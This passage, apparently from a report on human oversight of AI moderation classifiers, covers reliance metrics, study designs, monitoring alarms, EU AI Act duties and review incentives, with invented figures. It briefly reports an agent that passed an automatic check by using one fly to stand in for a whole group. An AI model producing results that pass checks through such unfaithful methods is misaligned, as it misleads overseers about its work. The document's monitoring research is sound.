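If reviewers correct fewer seeds of the same kinds after the upgrade, they may be deferring to the classifier, looking less carefully or demanding stronger evidence before they overturn a verdict. Asking them whether they trust the classifier won't show which of these is happening. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that someone can trust a system highly just because it agrees with them.

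Experiments often use the agreement fraction (the agreement rate from the start of this section) or the switch fraction. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the AI's answer. For ratings on a scale, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the weight of advice, the degree to which people shift their answer towards the AI's. For example, someone who first rates a post's severity as 2, sees an AI rating of 6 and settles on 5 has moved three quarters of the way. None of these measures takes into account whether the person or the AI was right.

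Two other measures do. Relative self-reliance covers cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, and it is the share in which the person kept the right answer. Relative AI reliance covers cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, and it is the share in which the person switched. In a keep-or-remove decision, somebody who agrees with a wrong verdict from the start will seldom correct it later. The correction rate is therefore roughly

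c = (share of the classifier's errors that reviewers judge correctly on their own) × (relative self-reliance)

This equation can distinguish harder errors from greater deference. Suppose reviewers judge 75% of A's errors correctly on their own and stick to their judgement in 80% of those cases, which gives a correction rate of 60%. After the upgrade to B, the rate falls to 40%. If reviewers judge only 50% of B's errors correctly on their own but still stick to their judgement in 80% of those cases, B's errors are harder. If they still judge 75% correctly but stick to their judgement in only 53% of those cases, they are deferring more.

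To use these measures, the platform has to know what a reviewer would have decided without the verdict. In 20 of the 22 experiments, people gave their own answer first. Asking moderators to do this would change their normal process and might reduce the deference the platform wants to measure. A less intrusive method is to show the same seeds to other reviewers without the verdict and use their success rate in the equation. Raees and Papangelis also note that nearly all the experiments tested novices and that few followed people's reliance over time, so the measures remain largely untested on experienced moderators in their second month with a classifier.

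#### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory separates two reasons for missing an error. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell wrong verdicts from correct ones. Response bias is how much evidence the person wants before calling a verdict wrong. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2025) applies this theory to people who check AI outputs for mistakes or unfairness.

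If reviewers' impressions follow the bell curves described earlier, the platform can calculate sensitivity, d′, from the two rates that it measures:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(c) − Φ⁻¹(w)

Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 2% becomes about −2.05. With A, a correction rate of 60% and a wrongful override rate of 2% give a sensitivity of 2.3. With B, suppose that the correction rate is 15% and the wrongful override rate is 0.5%, which give a sensitivity of 1.5. Reviewers overturn fewer verdicts of both kinds with B, and they may have become more cautious as well as less sensitive. If their sensitivity had stayed at 2.3, a wrongful override rate of 0.5% would go with a correction rate of 39%. Caution can therefore explain the fall in the correction rate from 60% to 39%, but not the further fall to 15%.

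Lower sensitivity could mean that the reviewers look less carefully or that the errors have become harder to spot, so the platform should make this comparison on the same kinds of seeded error. It also needs the wrongful override rate to separate sensitivity from response bias. The airport study could not separate them because it had no usable false-alarm figures. Screeners reject many bags for legitimate reasons, such as liquids in large bottles, and the system recorded only the total number of rejections.

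#### Time and information opened

The platform can also record how long reviewers spend on each post and whether they open the conversation around it. It has these figures for every post, so a change may show up well before it has results from 97 seeds. If reviewers stop opening conversations in the same month that they start missing threats that only make sense in context, they have probably changed how they check.

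These figures are ambiguous on their own. Reviewers might spend less time on B's posts because they have become careless, or because they have learned which verdicts don't need checking. More time is not always better either, since Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent longer with the weaker AI without opening significantly more of each application. If the platform sets a target for either figure, reviewers can meet it by leaving a post open or clicking on a conversation they don't read.

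### Choosing a study design

Even a good measure alone can't show that the upgrade caused a change. If reviewers miss more threats in the month after B arrives, the cause may be new slang that users invented that month. The platform needs a comparison, and the right one depends on how quickly people adapt.

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) distinguishes four effects. The paper defines them for people with and without an algorithm that stays the same throughout the study, but a platform could use classifier A in place of no algorithm. The table shows four hypothetical, randomly chosen groups of reviewers in the sixth month of such a study. Its figures are the invented ones from earlier examples, plus a new one in the last row.

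| Reviewers' experience with classifier B | Wrong decisions per 10,000 posts in month six |
|---|---|
| They have never used it | 700 |
| They use it for the first time | 200 |
| They have used it since month one | 425 |
| They used it until now and have just lost it | 760 |

The immediate effect is the difference between first-time users and people who have never used B, here 500 fewer mistakes. The habituation effect is the difference between long-term and first-time users, here 225 more mistakes. Adding the two gives the global effect, 275 fewer mistakes. The skilling effect is the difference between people who have just lost B and people who never had it, here 60 more mistakes. Reporting only the global effect would correctly show that B helps, but would hide the loss of almost half the initial benefit.

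Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour adapts to it.

#### Silent running

In silent running, the platform lets B judge live posts but hides its verdicts from reviewers. Combined with a blind audit, this measures B's error rate on real posts before B can affect anyone, and it supplies examples of B's own errors to use as seeds. Because nobody sees B's output, habits can't spread from one post to another, but silent running also can't be used to learn how people will react to B.

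#### Randomising by case

The platform could instead show B's verdict on a random half of posts and compare the results with those from the other half. This takes few reviewers and balances easy and hard posts across the two halves. It assumes that seeing a verdict on one post does not affect how a reviewer handles the next.

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, question this assumption in a trial from Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge who was deciding whether to release people before trial saw a risk score for cases with even numbers and no score for cases with odd numbers. Raji and Liu describe three ways in which the design itself could change how the judge uses the score:

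- The judge may follow scores more readily after seeing them often. If this happens only when at least 60% of cases have a score, a trial that shows scores in half of them will find no effect, even though full adoption would have a large one.
- The judge may have limited capacity to act on "high risk" warnings. A trial that shows half the warnings could then work well, while full adoption produces more than the judge can handle.
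- The judge may lose trust after seeing the score make mistakes. The result then depends on how many mistakes happen to appear during the trial.

Raji and Liu explore these mathematical models in simulations based on data from the trial. The models show how the estimate could be wrong, but don't establish that it was. The researchers who ran the original trial looked for spillover between cases and found none, although they acknowledged that their test may have been too weak to detect it.

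Spillover could easily hide complacency in the moderation team. Reviewers who get verdicts on only half of their posts have to keep reading carefully, so they may not become as complacent as they would after a full rollout. They may also carry lazier habits over to the posts without verdicts, which would make the classifier look better than it is. The same effect may have flattered the AI in the Polish colonoscopy trial.

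#### Randomising by reviewer

If some reviewers always use B and others never do, no reviewer carries habits from one condition into the other. This design assumes that reviewers don't influence each other, which is false if they swap tips or share a queue that B makes longer. Copying each other's habits would make the two groups more alike and the measured effect too small.

This design can detect slow changes if it runs long enough, but it gives only the global effect. By month six, nobody in the B group is new to B, so if the gap between the groups has narrowed since month one, the platform can't tell whether reviewers have relaxed or B has become less useful for the posts that users now write. The design also needs enough reviewers. With only 20, a few unusually careful people in one group could decide the result, even if the reviewers judge thousands of posts.

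#### Staggered rollout and withdrawal

In a staggered rollout, the platform randomly chooses when each reviewer starts to use B. In any month, it can compare reviewers who are new to B with reviewers who have used it for longer and are judging similar posts, which separates habituation from changes in the posts. This works only if reviewers do not change their behaviour beforehand because they expect to get B. Once everybody has B, the platform can no longer compare its users with people who have never used it.

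The platform can temporarily take B away from some reviewers to test how they work without it. Comparing the team before and after the withdrawal, as the Norwegian colonoscopy study did, can't rule out that something else changed in the meantime. Randomly choosing who loses B, and comparing them in the same month with people who never had it, removes that problem, but the platform then has to withhold a tool from some reviewers that may help them.

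Wang and Baiocchi combine these ideas in a "stepped double wedge" design, in which one group always has the algorithm, one never does, and others gain or lose it at random times. This design can measure all four effects without the bias that adaptation causes when researchers randomise by case. Its estimates are less precise, though, because splitting reviewers among so many groups leaves few in each. If the platform only wants to know whether B helps overall, it can randomise by reviewer instead, which takes fewer people.

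| Design | What it assumes | How spillover biases it | Can it detect slow effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Reviewers never see the hidden verdicts | It doesn't | No |
| Random by case | Each case leaves the next unaffected | Habits carry over between cases, which can hide or exaggerate the effect | Not reliably |
| Random by reviewer | Reviewers don't influence each other | Shared habits shrink the difference between groups | Yes, but only as part of the global effect |
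| Staggered rollout | As above, and nobody adapts in advance | New users may copy experienced ones | Yes, including habituation |
| Random withdrawal | As above, with a group that never had the AI | Reviewers without the AI may copy those who have it | Yes, including loss of unaided skill |

#### A deployment in peer review

The organisers of ICLR 2025 tried an AI tool that gives reviewers feedback on their reviews. The resulting study by Thakkar and colleagues, described by Baumann and colleagues, covered more than 20,000 reviews. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27% updated their reviews.

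The 27% reflects real behaviour on a large scale, but it has the same limitation as the platform's agreement rate. It would be the same whether reviewers fixed real mistakes or gave in to poor suggestions. People who don't know which version came first could rate the reviews from before and after the update to tell the difference.

That would still leave the slower effect unmeasured, in which reviewers write their first drafts less carefully once they expect an AI to check them. A single conference can't show this, because most reviewers would be using the tool for the first time. The organisers could look for it by giving the tool to randomly chosen reviewers for several years in a row and having people rate the first drafts without knowing who had used it.

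## Updating the harms model after launch

A study of classifier B can give a clear answer that is out of date within months, because managers change targets, reviewers leave, and users find new ways to phrase a threat. In continuous harms modelling, the team therefore treats the pre-launch analysis as a set of predictions to keep checking. They give each predicted harm an indicator, a threshold, an owner who must respond, and an action agreed in advance. If the predicted chain of events turns out to be wrong, they revise it.

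The platform could keep these predictions in a register like this one, whose figures are invented.

| Predicted harm | Indicator | Threshold | Owner | Agreed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers let more threats through | Share of 100 seeded errors corrected each month | 45% or less | Head of review | Find the cause, and return to classifier A if the rate falls below 20% |
| Reviewers remove more harmless posts | Share of correct verdicts overturned, from a blind audit | Above 2% | Head of review | Check the instructions and the most common mistakes |
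| People wait too long for an appeal | Average wait | Over three days | Appeals manager | Move staff from review to appeals |
| Wrong decisions spoil the next classifier's training data | Share of stored labels that the audit contradicts | Above 5% | Head of data | Stop training on reviewers' decisions |

The owner column is easy to neglect. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on three workshops held by NIST, the US standards agency. One participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" A head of review who can see the correction rate falling but can't change the hourly target or withdraw the classifier can only report the problem.

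### Setting the alarm

Some months will look bad by chance. If reviewers really correct 60% of seeds and see 100 a month, the standard error of the monthly figure is √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or about 4.9 percentage points. An alarm set three standard errors below the baseline would therefore trigger below about 45%. The table shows how this alarm would perform.

| True correction rate | Chance of an alarm in a given month | Average wait for the first alarm |
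|---|---|---|
| 60% (no change) | 0.2% | About 50 years |
| 55% | 3% | About 3 years |
| 50% | 18% | 5 to 6 months |
| 40% | 87% | Just over a month |

The alarm almost never goes off without cause, but it is slow to detect a modest decline. Pooling the last three months helps, because with 300 seeds the three-standard-error limit rises to about 51%. A true rate of 50% that had lasted three months would then set off the alarm about 70% of the time.

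These figures are right only if the platform knows the baseline. If it measured the 60% in a single month with 100 seeds, the true figure could easily be 55%, and false alarms would then come about every three years instead of every 50. Seeding for several months before the upgrade would reduce this problem.

If reviewers never overturn a correct verdict, the upgrade starts to do harm only when the rate falls below 20%. At 45%, B's process leaves 275 errors in 10,000 posts, still fewer than the 400 that A's process left. The register therefore needs two thresholds, one for alerting the team that something has changed and a lower one at which the team should undo the upgrade.

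### Why watching the model is not enough

Many organisations already monitor their models for drift, a change in the data a model receives or in how well it handles that data. Such monitoring would not have helped in the following invented record, because B's accuracy stays the same while the review gets worse.

| Month after the upgrade | B's error rate | Seeds corrected, out of 100 | Errors left in 10,000 posts |
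|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 61 | 195 |
| 2 | 5% | 56 | 220 |
| 3 | 5% | 49 | 255 |
| 4 | 5% | 41 | 295 |

A drift monitor would report four normal months. If its labels came from the reviewers' decisions, it would even report that B was improving.

Rao and colleagues separate these two kinds of monitoring. Their "functionality" category covers whether the system still works as intended, including drift, and their "human factors" category covers how people interact with it. One workshop participant asked how to document "interpretive drift", meaning changes in users' behaviour that result from using a system. Human factors came up more often, relative to other topics, among participants than in the published literature, and the category had the widest range of unsolved problems. Rao and colleagues think this could mean researchers have neglected it.

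### Finding out why the rate fell

In month four, the correction rate drops below 45%, which triggers the alarm. The team had originally expected such a drop because reviewers would come to trust B and stop looking closely. But the seeds may have become harder, since the platform needs new ones each month, or the reviewers may have too little time. These explanations lead to different predictions.

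| Explanation | Same seeds, shown without B's verdict | Busy and quiet hours | A lower hourly target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers trust B too much | Reviewers do as well as they used to | Little difference | Little improvement |
| The seeds are harder | Reviewers do worse than they used to | Little difference | Little improvement |
| Reviewers have too much work | Reviewers do worse, unless they get extra time | More misses in busy hours | Reviewers recover |

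Suppose the team finds that managers raised the hourly target by a third in month two because B's test results were good. Reviewers who see the seeds without B's verdict, and with no time limit, do as well as before, so the seeds are not harder, which leaves trust and workload as possible explanations. For the next two months, the platform returns a randomly chosen half of the reviewers to the old target. They correct 58 of 100 seeds, while the others correct 40 of 100. Chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 100.

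Workload now looks like the main cause, although the reviewers with the old target may have tried harder because they guessed what the platform was testing. The team should change its harms model, in which B's reliability led reviewers to trust it and so miss errors. The new model should show that B's reliability raised managers' expectations, which led to a higher target and less time per post. The STPA analysis had listed that scenario, but the register had no indicator for it.

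The new entry needs time per post as an early indicator, and whoever sets the target should own the entry. The agreed action would be to lower the target, which costs less than going back to A. Warning reviewers not to trust the classifier too much would probably have achieved little.

The team should also record that its original prediction failed. It had expected the correction rate to fall below 20% within 12 weeks, but the rate was still 49% in month three. Quietly changing the prediction to "a noticeable decline" would make the team's forecasts look better than they are. Excessive trust should stay in the register, though, because two months with the old target can't show whether reviewers will check less carefully after a year.

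### What should reopen the analysis

Alarms can detect only the harms that somebody thought to measure, so some events should prompt the team to redo the whole analysis even if every indicator looks normal. In March 2026 the Council on Criminal Justice, an American think tank, published a framework for assessing AI in criminal justice. Its *Appendix H* recommends reassessing "substantial-risk" systems every year, and immediately after any of five kinds of event. The table applies this list of events to content moderation, which the list was not written for.

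| Event on the platform | Matching trigger in the framework |
|---|---|
| A new version of the classifier | System changes, if the update alters core functions, learning or decision logic |
| The classifier starts to judge posts in another language | Scope expansion |
| Reviewers repeatedly approve the same kind of threat | Performance issues |
| Speakers of one dialect lose more harmless posts | Rights concerns |
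| A new law changes what the platform must remove | Environmental changes |
| A third of the reviewers leave | None |
| Managers raise the hourly target | None |

The last two rows matter most in this example. The new target would eventually count as a performance issue, but only after somebody had noticed the damage. The framework also expects vendors to do the new assessment, and a vendor may not know that its customer has changed a target or lost staff. The platform would have to include such changes in its own list and tell the vendor about them. The Council on Criminal Justice advises agencies to negotiate monitoring responsibilities in their contracts, which would be a good place to require this.

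The yearly review would also come late. Suppose the team handles 10,000 posts a month and the correction rate stays at 40% after the alarm in month four. Each month would then bring 100 more errors than at a 60% rate, so waiting until month 12 would add 800 errors.

Some vendors release updates too quickly for a team to repeat the full analysis after each one. A platform could rerun its seeded-error tests after a minor update and save the full analysis for a new model, a new use, a change in staffing or targets, or a serious incident. It would still need the yearly review, since a dozen minor updates can together change a classifier as much as replacing it would.

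### Legal duties and official guidance

The EU AI Act contains the most detailed binding rules on these questions. It applies them to "high-risk" systems, which include many AI medical devices and software that screens job applicants. The rules would cover a European employer whose recruiters worked with an AI like Dell'Acqua's, but probably not the moderation team, because the Act does not list content moderation as a high-risk use.

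In July 2026, the European Union amended the Act with the AI Omnibus, a law that postponed many of the duties. Providers are the companies that develop a system, and deployers are the organisations that use it.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Provider | A design that lets people oversee the system effectively and stay aware of automation bias | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
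| 26 | Deployer | Competent, trained overseers with authority and support, and monitoring of the system in use | Same dates as Article 14 |
| 72 | Provider | Collection and analysis of data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime | Formally 2 August 2026, but see below |

As of October 2026, nobody yet has to comply with Article 14 or 26. Article 72 seems to be in force but to have almost nothing to apply to before December 2027. It lies outside the chapter that the Omnibus postponed, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the Act's general start date of August 2026 did not change. But the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are in the postponed chapter, and the amended Act exempts most systems already on the market when that chapter takes effect, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The European Commission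 has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plans, which could leave providers three months to use them.

The exemption for systems intended for public authorities ends on 2 August 2030. Until then, an old system could remain exempt even if the authority using it halves its review staff, because only a change in the system's design would end the exemption early.

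Article 72 also places the monitoring duty on the provider, the company least able to see how review is going. According to the text reproduced in Springlex's *Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan for high-risk AI systems*, the data "may be provided by deployers", but a provider that receives only error reports won't learn that reviewers have started to skim. Article 26 addresses review more directly by requiring that deployers' overseers have "the necessary competence, training and authority", as reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. Neither article sets a minimum correction rate, so an organisation could formally comply even if its reviewers catch very few errors.

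NIST has published no equivalent for the United States. Rao and colleagues survey the difficulties of monitoring deployed AI and record practitioners' repeated calls for guidance, but they do not provide it. Participants wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction, but the report recommends no figures. It also does not specify who should monitor a system, how often, or what should trigger a new evaluation.

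### Should the law require human oversight?

Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argues that they can do harm. He says the evidence suggests that people can't do the job these policies give them, because they defer to bad advice and override good advice. Yet, he argues, the policies make it look as if somebody is catching the mistakes, which helps governments justify flawed systems and lets agencies and vendors avoid blame. Similarly, in the English exam described earlier, confirmation by staff made the software's accusations of cheating look trustworthy.

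Green proposes that agencies show, before they adopt an algorithm, that using it is appropriate and that the planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the agencies' case and reject it.

There is a good case for oversight rules too. Without them, a platform could dismiss its reviewers to save money even if they were catching most of the classifier's errors. A human reviewer can also consider facts the software never received, and gives people harmed by a decision somebody to appeal to. A rule like Article 26 requires the person overseeing the system to have training and authority, not just to be present.

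The moderation example suggests that a simple requirement for human review could be right for one classifier and wrong for another. In the earlier version, where reviewers overturn 2% of correct verdicts with either classifier, review removes many of A's errors but adds to B's, yet the platform can truthfully say in both cases that a person checked every post. Green's objection is strong against a rule that would accept both arrangements without evidence, but much weaker against one that requires organisations to measure how well their reviewers perform. Such a rule would keep most of the benefits that supporters of oversight want.

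In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) share Green's doubts about simply adding a person. But they conclude that AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with several steps, will always need human oversight. For that oversight to work, they say, overseers must know what the system can and can't do, see enough of what it is doing, have real control over it, and be able to step in soon enough.

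Their main example comes from a biology laboratory, where researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent's answer fell within the accepted range, so it passed an automatic check. A researcher then went through the agent's steps and found that it had used one fly to stand in for the whole group, and that this fly happened to be close to the average. The researcher who caught this was a specialist whose job was to test the agent. An employee with 80 other outputs to approve that day would probably have accepted the answer. Reading the record can also be a lot of work. In another example, five agents exchanged 90 messages, or 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

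Passi and Singh also write that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent. They did not measure this, and all the fieldwork examples in the primer come from one laboratory. Their advice to deployers is more useful for the register. They recommend that organisations decide in advance who can halt a system, demand its records or contest its output, and give those people time to do this.

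### What monitoring costs, and who bears it

Participants in the NIST workshops named cost as a barrier to monitoring. For the moderation team, 100 seeds add only 1% to a monthly workload of 10,000 posts, while a blind audit of 1,000 posts adds 10%. Most of the cost of seeding comes from finding and checking new examples. If each seed costs $5 to prepare, seeding costs $500 a month. If each wrong decision costs the platform $100, as in the earlier example about bonuses, a fall in the correction rate from 60% to 40% with classifier B costs $10,000 a month. The seeds then save far more than they cost if they lead the platform to fix the problem even a few weeks sooner. With a classifier that is wrong on 0.1% of posts, the same fall costs only $200 a month, so monthly seeding would be worthwhile only if some of the errors were far more serious than average.

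Seeding also burdens reviewers in ways this calculation leaves out. In a 2022 meta-analysis, Daniel Ravid and colleagues found that electronic monitoring at work increases stress, and they found no evidence that it improves performance. Workers minded less when employers were open about the monitoring and made it less intrusive. The studies they analyzed mostly concern monitoring of individuals, and reviewers may find seeding easier to accept if it reports only a team average. But some seeds have to contain real threats or abuse, which exposes moderators to more of the material that makes their job hard.

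The results can also lead a platform to blame the wrong people. Passi and Singh use the term "moral crumple zones", coined by the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, for people who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. In the upgrade example, the reviewers with the lowest scores could have been those who tried hardest to meet the new target. If the platform had disciplined them, it would have punished them for their managers' decision, and the other reviewers would have learned to watch for seeds instead of threats.

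The platform can tell reviewers that it plants errors, share the team's results with them, and keep individual scores out of decisions about pay and discipline, because 100 planted errors a month are too few to support those decisions. If the platform instead bought an AI system to evaluate each moderator's performance, the AI Act would generally class that system as high-risk, even though the classifier it was meant to monitor is not high-risk.

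## Changes that keep review effective

Lowering the hourly target helped the moderation team because its reviewers were short of time. It would have done little for reviewers who trusted the classifier too much or had decided that checking wasn't worth the effort. A platform therefore needs to know why its reviewers miss errors before it picks a remedy. It also needs to track the wrongful override rate, because a change that makes reviewers more suspicious can lead them to overturn correct verdicts.

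### Asking for the reviewer's judgement first

When automation bias is the problem, the platform can use cognitive forcing functions, which are measures meant to make reviewers think before they accept a verdict. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), they come from medicine and aviation, where people use checklists or have to consider an alternative diagnosis before accepting the obvious one.

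Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of delaying an AI's suggestion on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and were asked to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others could see them only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

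| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing reduced the share of people who followed a wrong suggestion from 64% to 48%, but did not significantly change overall accuracy. The three versions of forcing didn't differ significantly from each other, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than waiting.

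These averages imply that people were somewhat less accurate with forcing when the AI was right, at about 67% compared with 72% without it. If those rates carried over to an AI that is wrong only 5% of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy from about 69% to 65%. The difference on correct suggestions may be due to chance, but it is a reason to test forcing with a classifier as accurate as the one the platform uses.

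Participants also found the forcing designs more complex. Those who enjoy effortful thinking seemed to benefit more than others when the researchers counted both choices, but both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the ingredient to remove. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forcing made automation bias worse, and mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians. A moderator who has to dismiss the same prompt 500 times a day may stop reading it.

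Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's is meant to prevent anchoring, in which the AI's answer pulls their judgement towards it. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) assumes that this happens only if people see the AI's answer before they have made up their minds. But people can also anchor on their own first answer. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), participants who received a price prediction without an explanation stayed closer to their first answer.

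The method also reveals who changes their mind. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), a study of workers' concerns about their image, used it partly to show workers that their use of the AI's advice was being tracked. A platform that used the method would learn how often its moderators defer to the classifier, but a moderator afraid of looking dependent might reject good advice.

The platform could avoid some of these problems by never showing reviewers the verdict. It would compare their decisions with the classifier's and send disagreements to a second person, much as the ScreenTrustCAD trial did in breast screening. In the invented example, people alone get 700 of 10,000 posts wrong and classifier B gets 500 wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, they share about 35 and disagree on about 1,130 posts. A second reviewer who settles 70% of the disagreements correctly leaves 339 errors, which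 with the 35 shared mistakes makes 374. That is better than the old process's 400, but it requires 11% more reviews and gives up any time that seeing the verdict would save. The improvement also depends on people and B making different mistakes. If they shared 400, the new process could never do better than the old one.

Another option is to show reviewers evidence without a recommendation. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) randomly assigned 290 people to five conditions, including evidence alone and an ordinary recommendation, and measured sensitivity and response bias separately. A platform comparing two displays should also measure them separately, because both displays could produce the same number of errors while one leaves more threats online.

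### Breaks, rotation and periods without AI

Reviewers whose vigilance declines need breaks or a change of task. Mackworth's participants were missing more signals within half an hour, so a platform might move reviewers to other work at about that point. This is a guess based on people watching a clock, and the move wouldn't help reviewers who skim because they trust the classifier.

Periods without AI are meant to prevent deskilling and overreliance. Wharton researcher Prasanna Tambe suggests that firms periodically remove access to AI, but Wharton's report of the suggestion gives no test of it. The Polish colonoscopy study gives reason to doubt that this is enough, because its doctors regularly worked without AI and found fewer growths in those examinations than they had before. In medicine, practice on past cases might be safer, because a missed growth would not harm anyone.

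For moderators, a small improvement in review would offset the errors that such periods add. Suppose moderators judge 5% of posts without seeing B's verdicts and get 7% of those wrong. The practice makes up for those errors if it raises their correction rate on the other posts from 15% to about 18%. The platform also gets labels that B's verdicts haven't influenced, which it can use to test B if a second person checks them.

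### Paying people to find planted errors

If reviewers decide checking isn't worth the effort, the platform can change what they earn from it. Paying for accuracy becomes very expensive as a classifier improves, because of the contracting paradox. In the earlier example, checking a post took ten cents' worth of effort and caught 80% of errors, so the platform had to pay a bonus of $125 for each correct decision when the classifier was wrong on 0.1% of posts.

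If the platform plants known errors in 5% of cases, about 5.1% of cases contain an error, counting the classifier's own mistakes. The required bonus then falls to $0.125/0.051, or about $2.45, but the platform still pays it on almost every case, including all those in which the reviewer did nothing useful.

Yin and colleagues propose paying the bonus only when a reviewer corrects a planted error, which they call a sentinel. The reviewer earns it on 4% of cases (0.05 × 0.8), so it has to be $2.50 to match the ten cents of effort per case. It therefore costs the platform an average of ten cents per case. The table also includes $5 for preparing each planted error and, as before, $100 for each wrong decision.

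| Classifier's error rate | Cost per post, paying for every correct decision | Cost per post, paying only for planted errors | Cost per post with no review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3.23 | $2.37 | $10.00 |
| 5% | $3.48 | $1.37 | $5.00 |
| 3% | $4.74 | $0.97 | $3.00 |
| 0.1% | $125.00 | $0.39 | $0.10 |

Each upgrade again saves the platform money. The scheme stops the platform from overpaying for attention, but it can't make careful checking worth the effort when the classifier makes as few ordinary errors as it does in the last row.

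Yin and colleagues proved that planted errors can sustain a minimum level of effort at a finite cost, however accurate the AI becomes. In their simplest example, a reviewer's effort runs from 0 to 1 and equals the share of planted errors multiplied by the bonus. With 5% planted errors and a bonus of 10 units, effort is 0.5, and the reviewer corrects half of the AI's mistakes, however many it makes. The proof assumes that reviewers know how often errors are planted but can't tell which cases contain them.

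It also assumes that a reviewer who doesn't find an error accepts the AI's output. In a keep-or-remove decision, a reviewer could overturn every verdict, which would catch every planted error and earn 12.5 cents per case for no effort. To prevent this, the platform would have to deduct money when a reviewer overturns a verdict that it knows is correct.

As far as the published experiments show, nobody has tested this scheme on people. Yin and colleagues simulated it with existing data from a political survey and a study of proteins, using assumed formulas for how reviewers respond to pay. The simulated scheme reduced the budget needed for equally precise estimates by about 80% for the survey and 70% for the protein study.

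The closest experiment with real payments is by Holstein and colleagues, though they did not plant errors. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, people could accept the AI's answer or solve it themselves. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. The other two groups earned 3 pence for every correct answer, plus a bonus if they had solved the image themselves. The bonus was 3 pence on any image for one group, and 6 pence for the other, but only on images where the AI's confidence was low.

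| Payment | Accepted the AI's answer without solving | Accuracy | Images completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 51% | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| Flat bonus | 13% | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| Bonus when the AI was unsure | 20% | 65.3% | 23.6 |

People clearly responded to the money, but the evidence that they became more accurate is weak. The targeted bonus raised accuracy by one percentage point, or 0.09 standard deviations. Holstein and colleagues report this as highly significant using a weighted test, but a difference this small between two groups of 60 people would not be statistically significant in an ordinary comparison. People with the targeted bonus also worked more slowly and reported a higher mental load. They ended up with about 15 correct answers each, compared with about 16 for people with no bonus.

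Many people with the flat bonus chose to solve an image and then gave the AI's answer anyway. Some of them probably agreed with the AI, but others said they did it for the bonus. Planted errors would prevent this trick, because copying a wrong verdict would earn nothing.

### Automating the confident cases

The platform could also let the classifier decide the cases in which its verdict is almost certainly right and have people decide the rest. Errors would then be much more common among the cases people see, which addresses both the rare-target effect and the incentive problem. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) explored this approach for moderation because having a person make every decision does not scale.

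The hard part is choosing the cutoff. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky do this by measuring how people respond to the AI. They showed 1,501 people statements from Wikipedia, along with an estimate of the probability that each was true from GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. Participants could search the web and earned more for correct answers.

Let V(x) be the share of statements that people classify correctly when the AI gives a probability x of being true. Following the AI would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The AI should decide alone whenever this probability is higher than V(x). At x = 50%, following the AI would be right half the time, while people were right 62% of the time. At x = 81%, people were right about 79% of the time, so they would have done slightly better by following the AI. The thresholds were 33% and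 69%, with people deciding the statements in between.

Agarwal and colleagues then used V to predict how well five policies would work, and tested the policies on about 2,000 other people. Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The table shows four of these policies and the AI alone. Times are averages over all statements, including those that people never saw.

| Who decides | Accuracy | People's time per statement |
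|---|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People who see the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI alone | 73.3% | None |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its help | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its help | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Dividing the work between the AI and people was more accurate than having people check everything, and it took less than half the time. Showing people the AI's probability on the cases left to them made almost no difference. A platform could therefore hide the AI's verdict on those cases, which would remove the risk of automation bias with little or no loss of accuracy.

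Inattention explains only part of this result. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was completely unsure, but this had only a small effect on their judgement. Their main mistake was trusting their own information too much. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would have added just 0.1 points. Telling these people to be more sceptical of the AI would probably have made their judgements less accurate.

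#### When the model is confidently wrong

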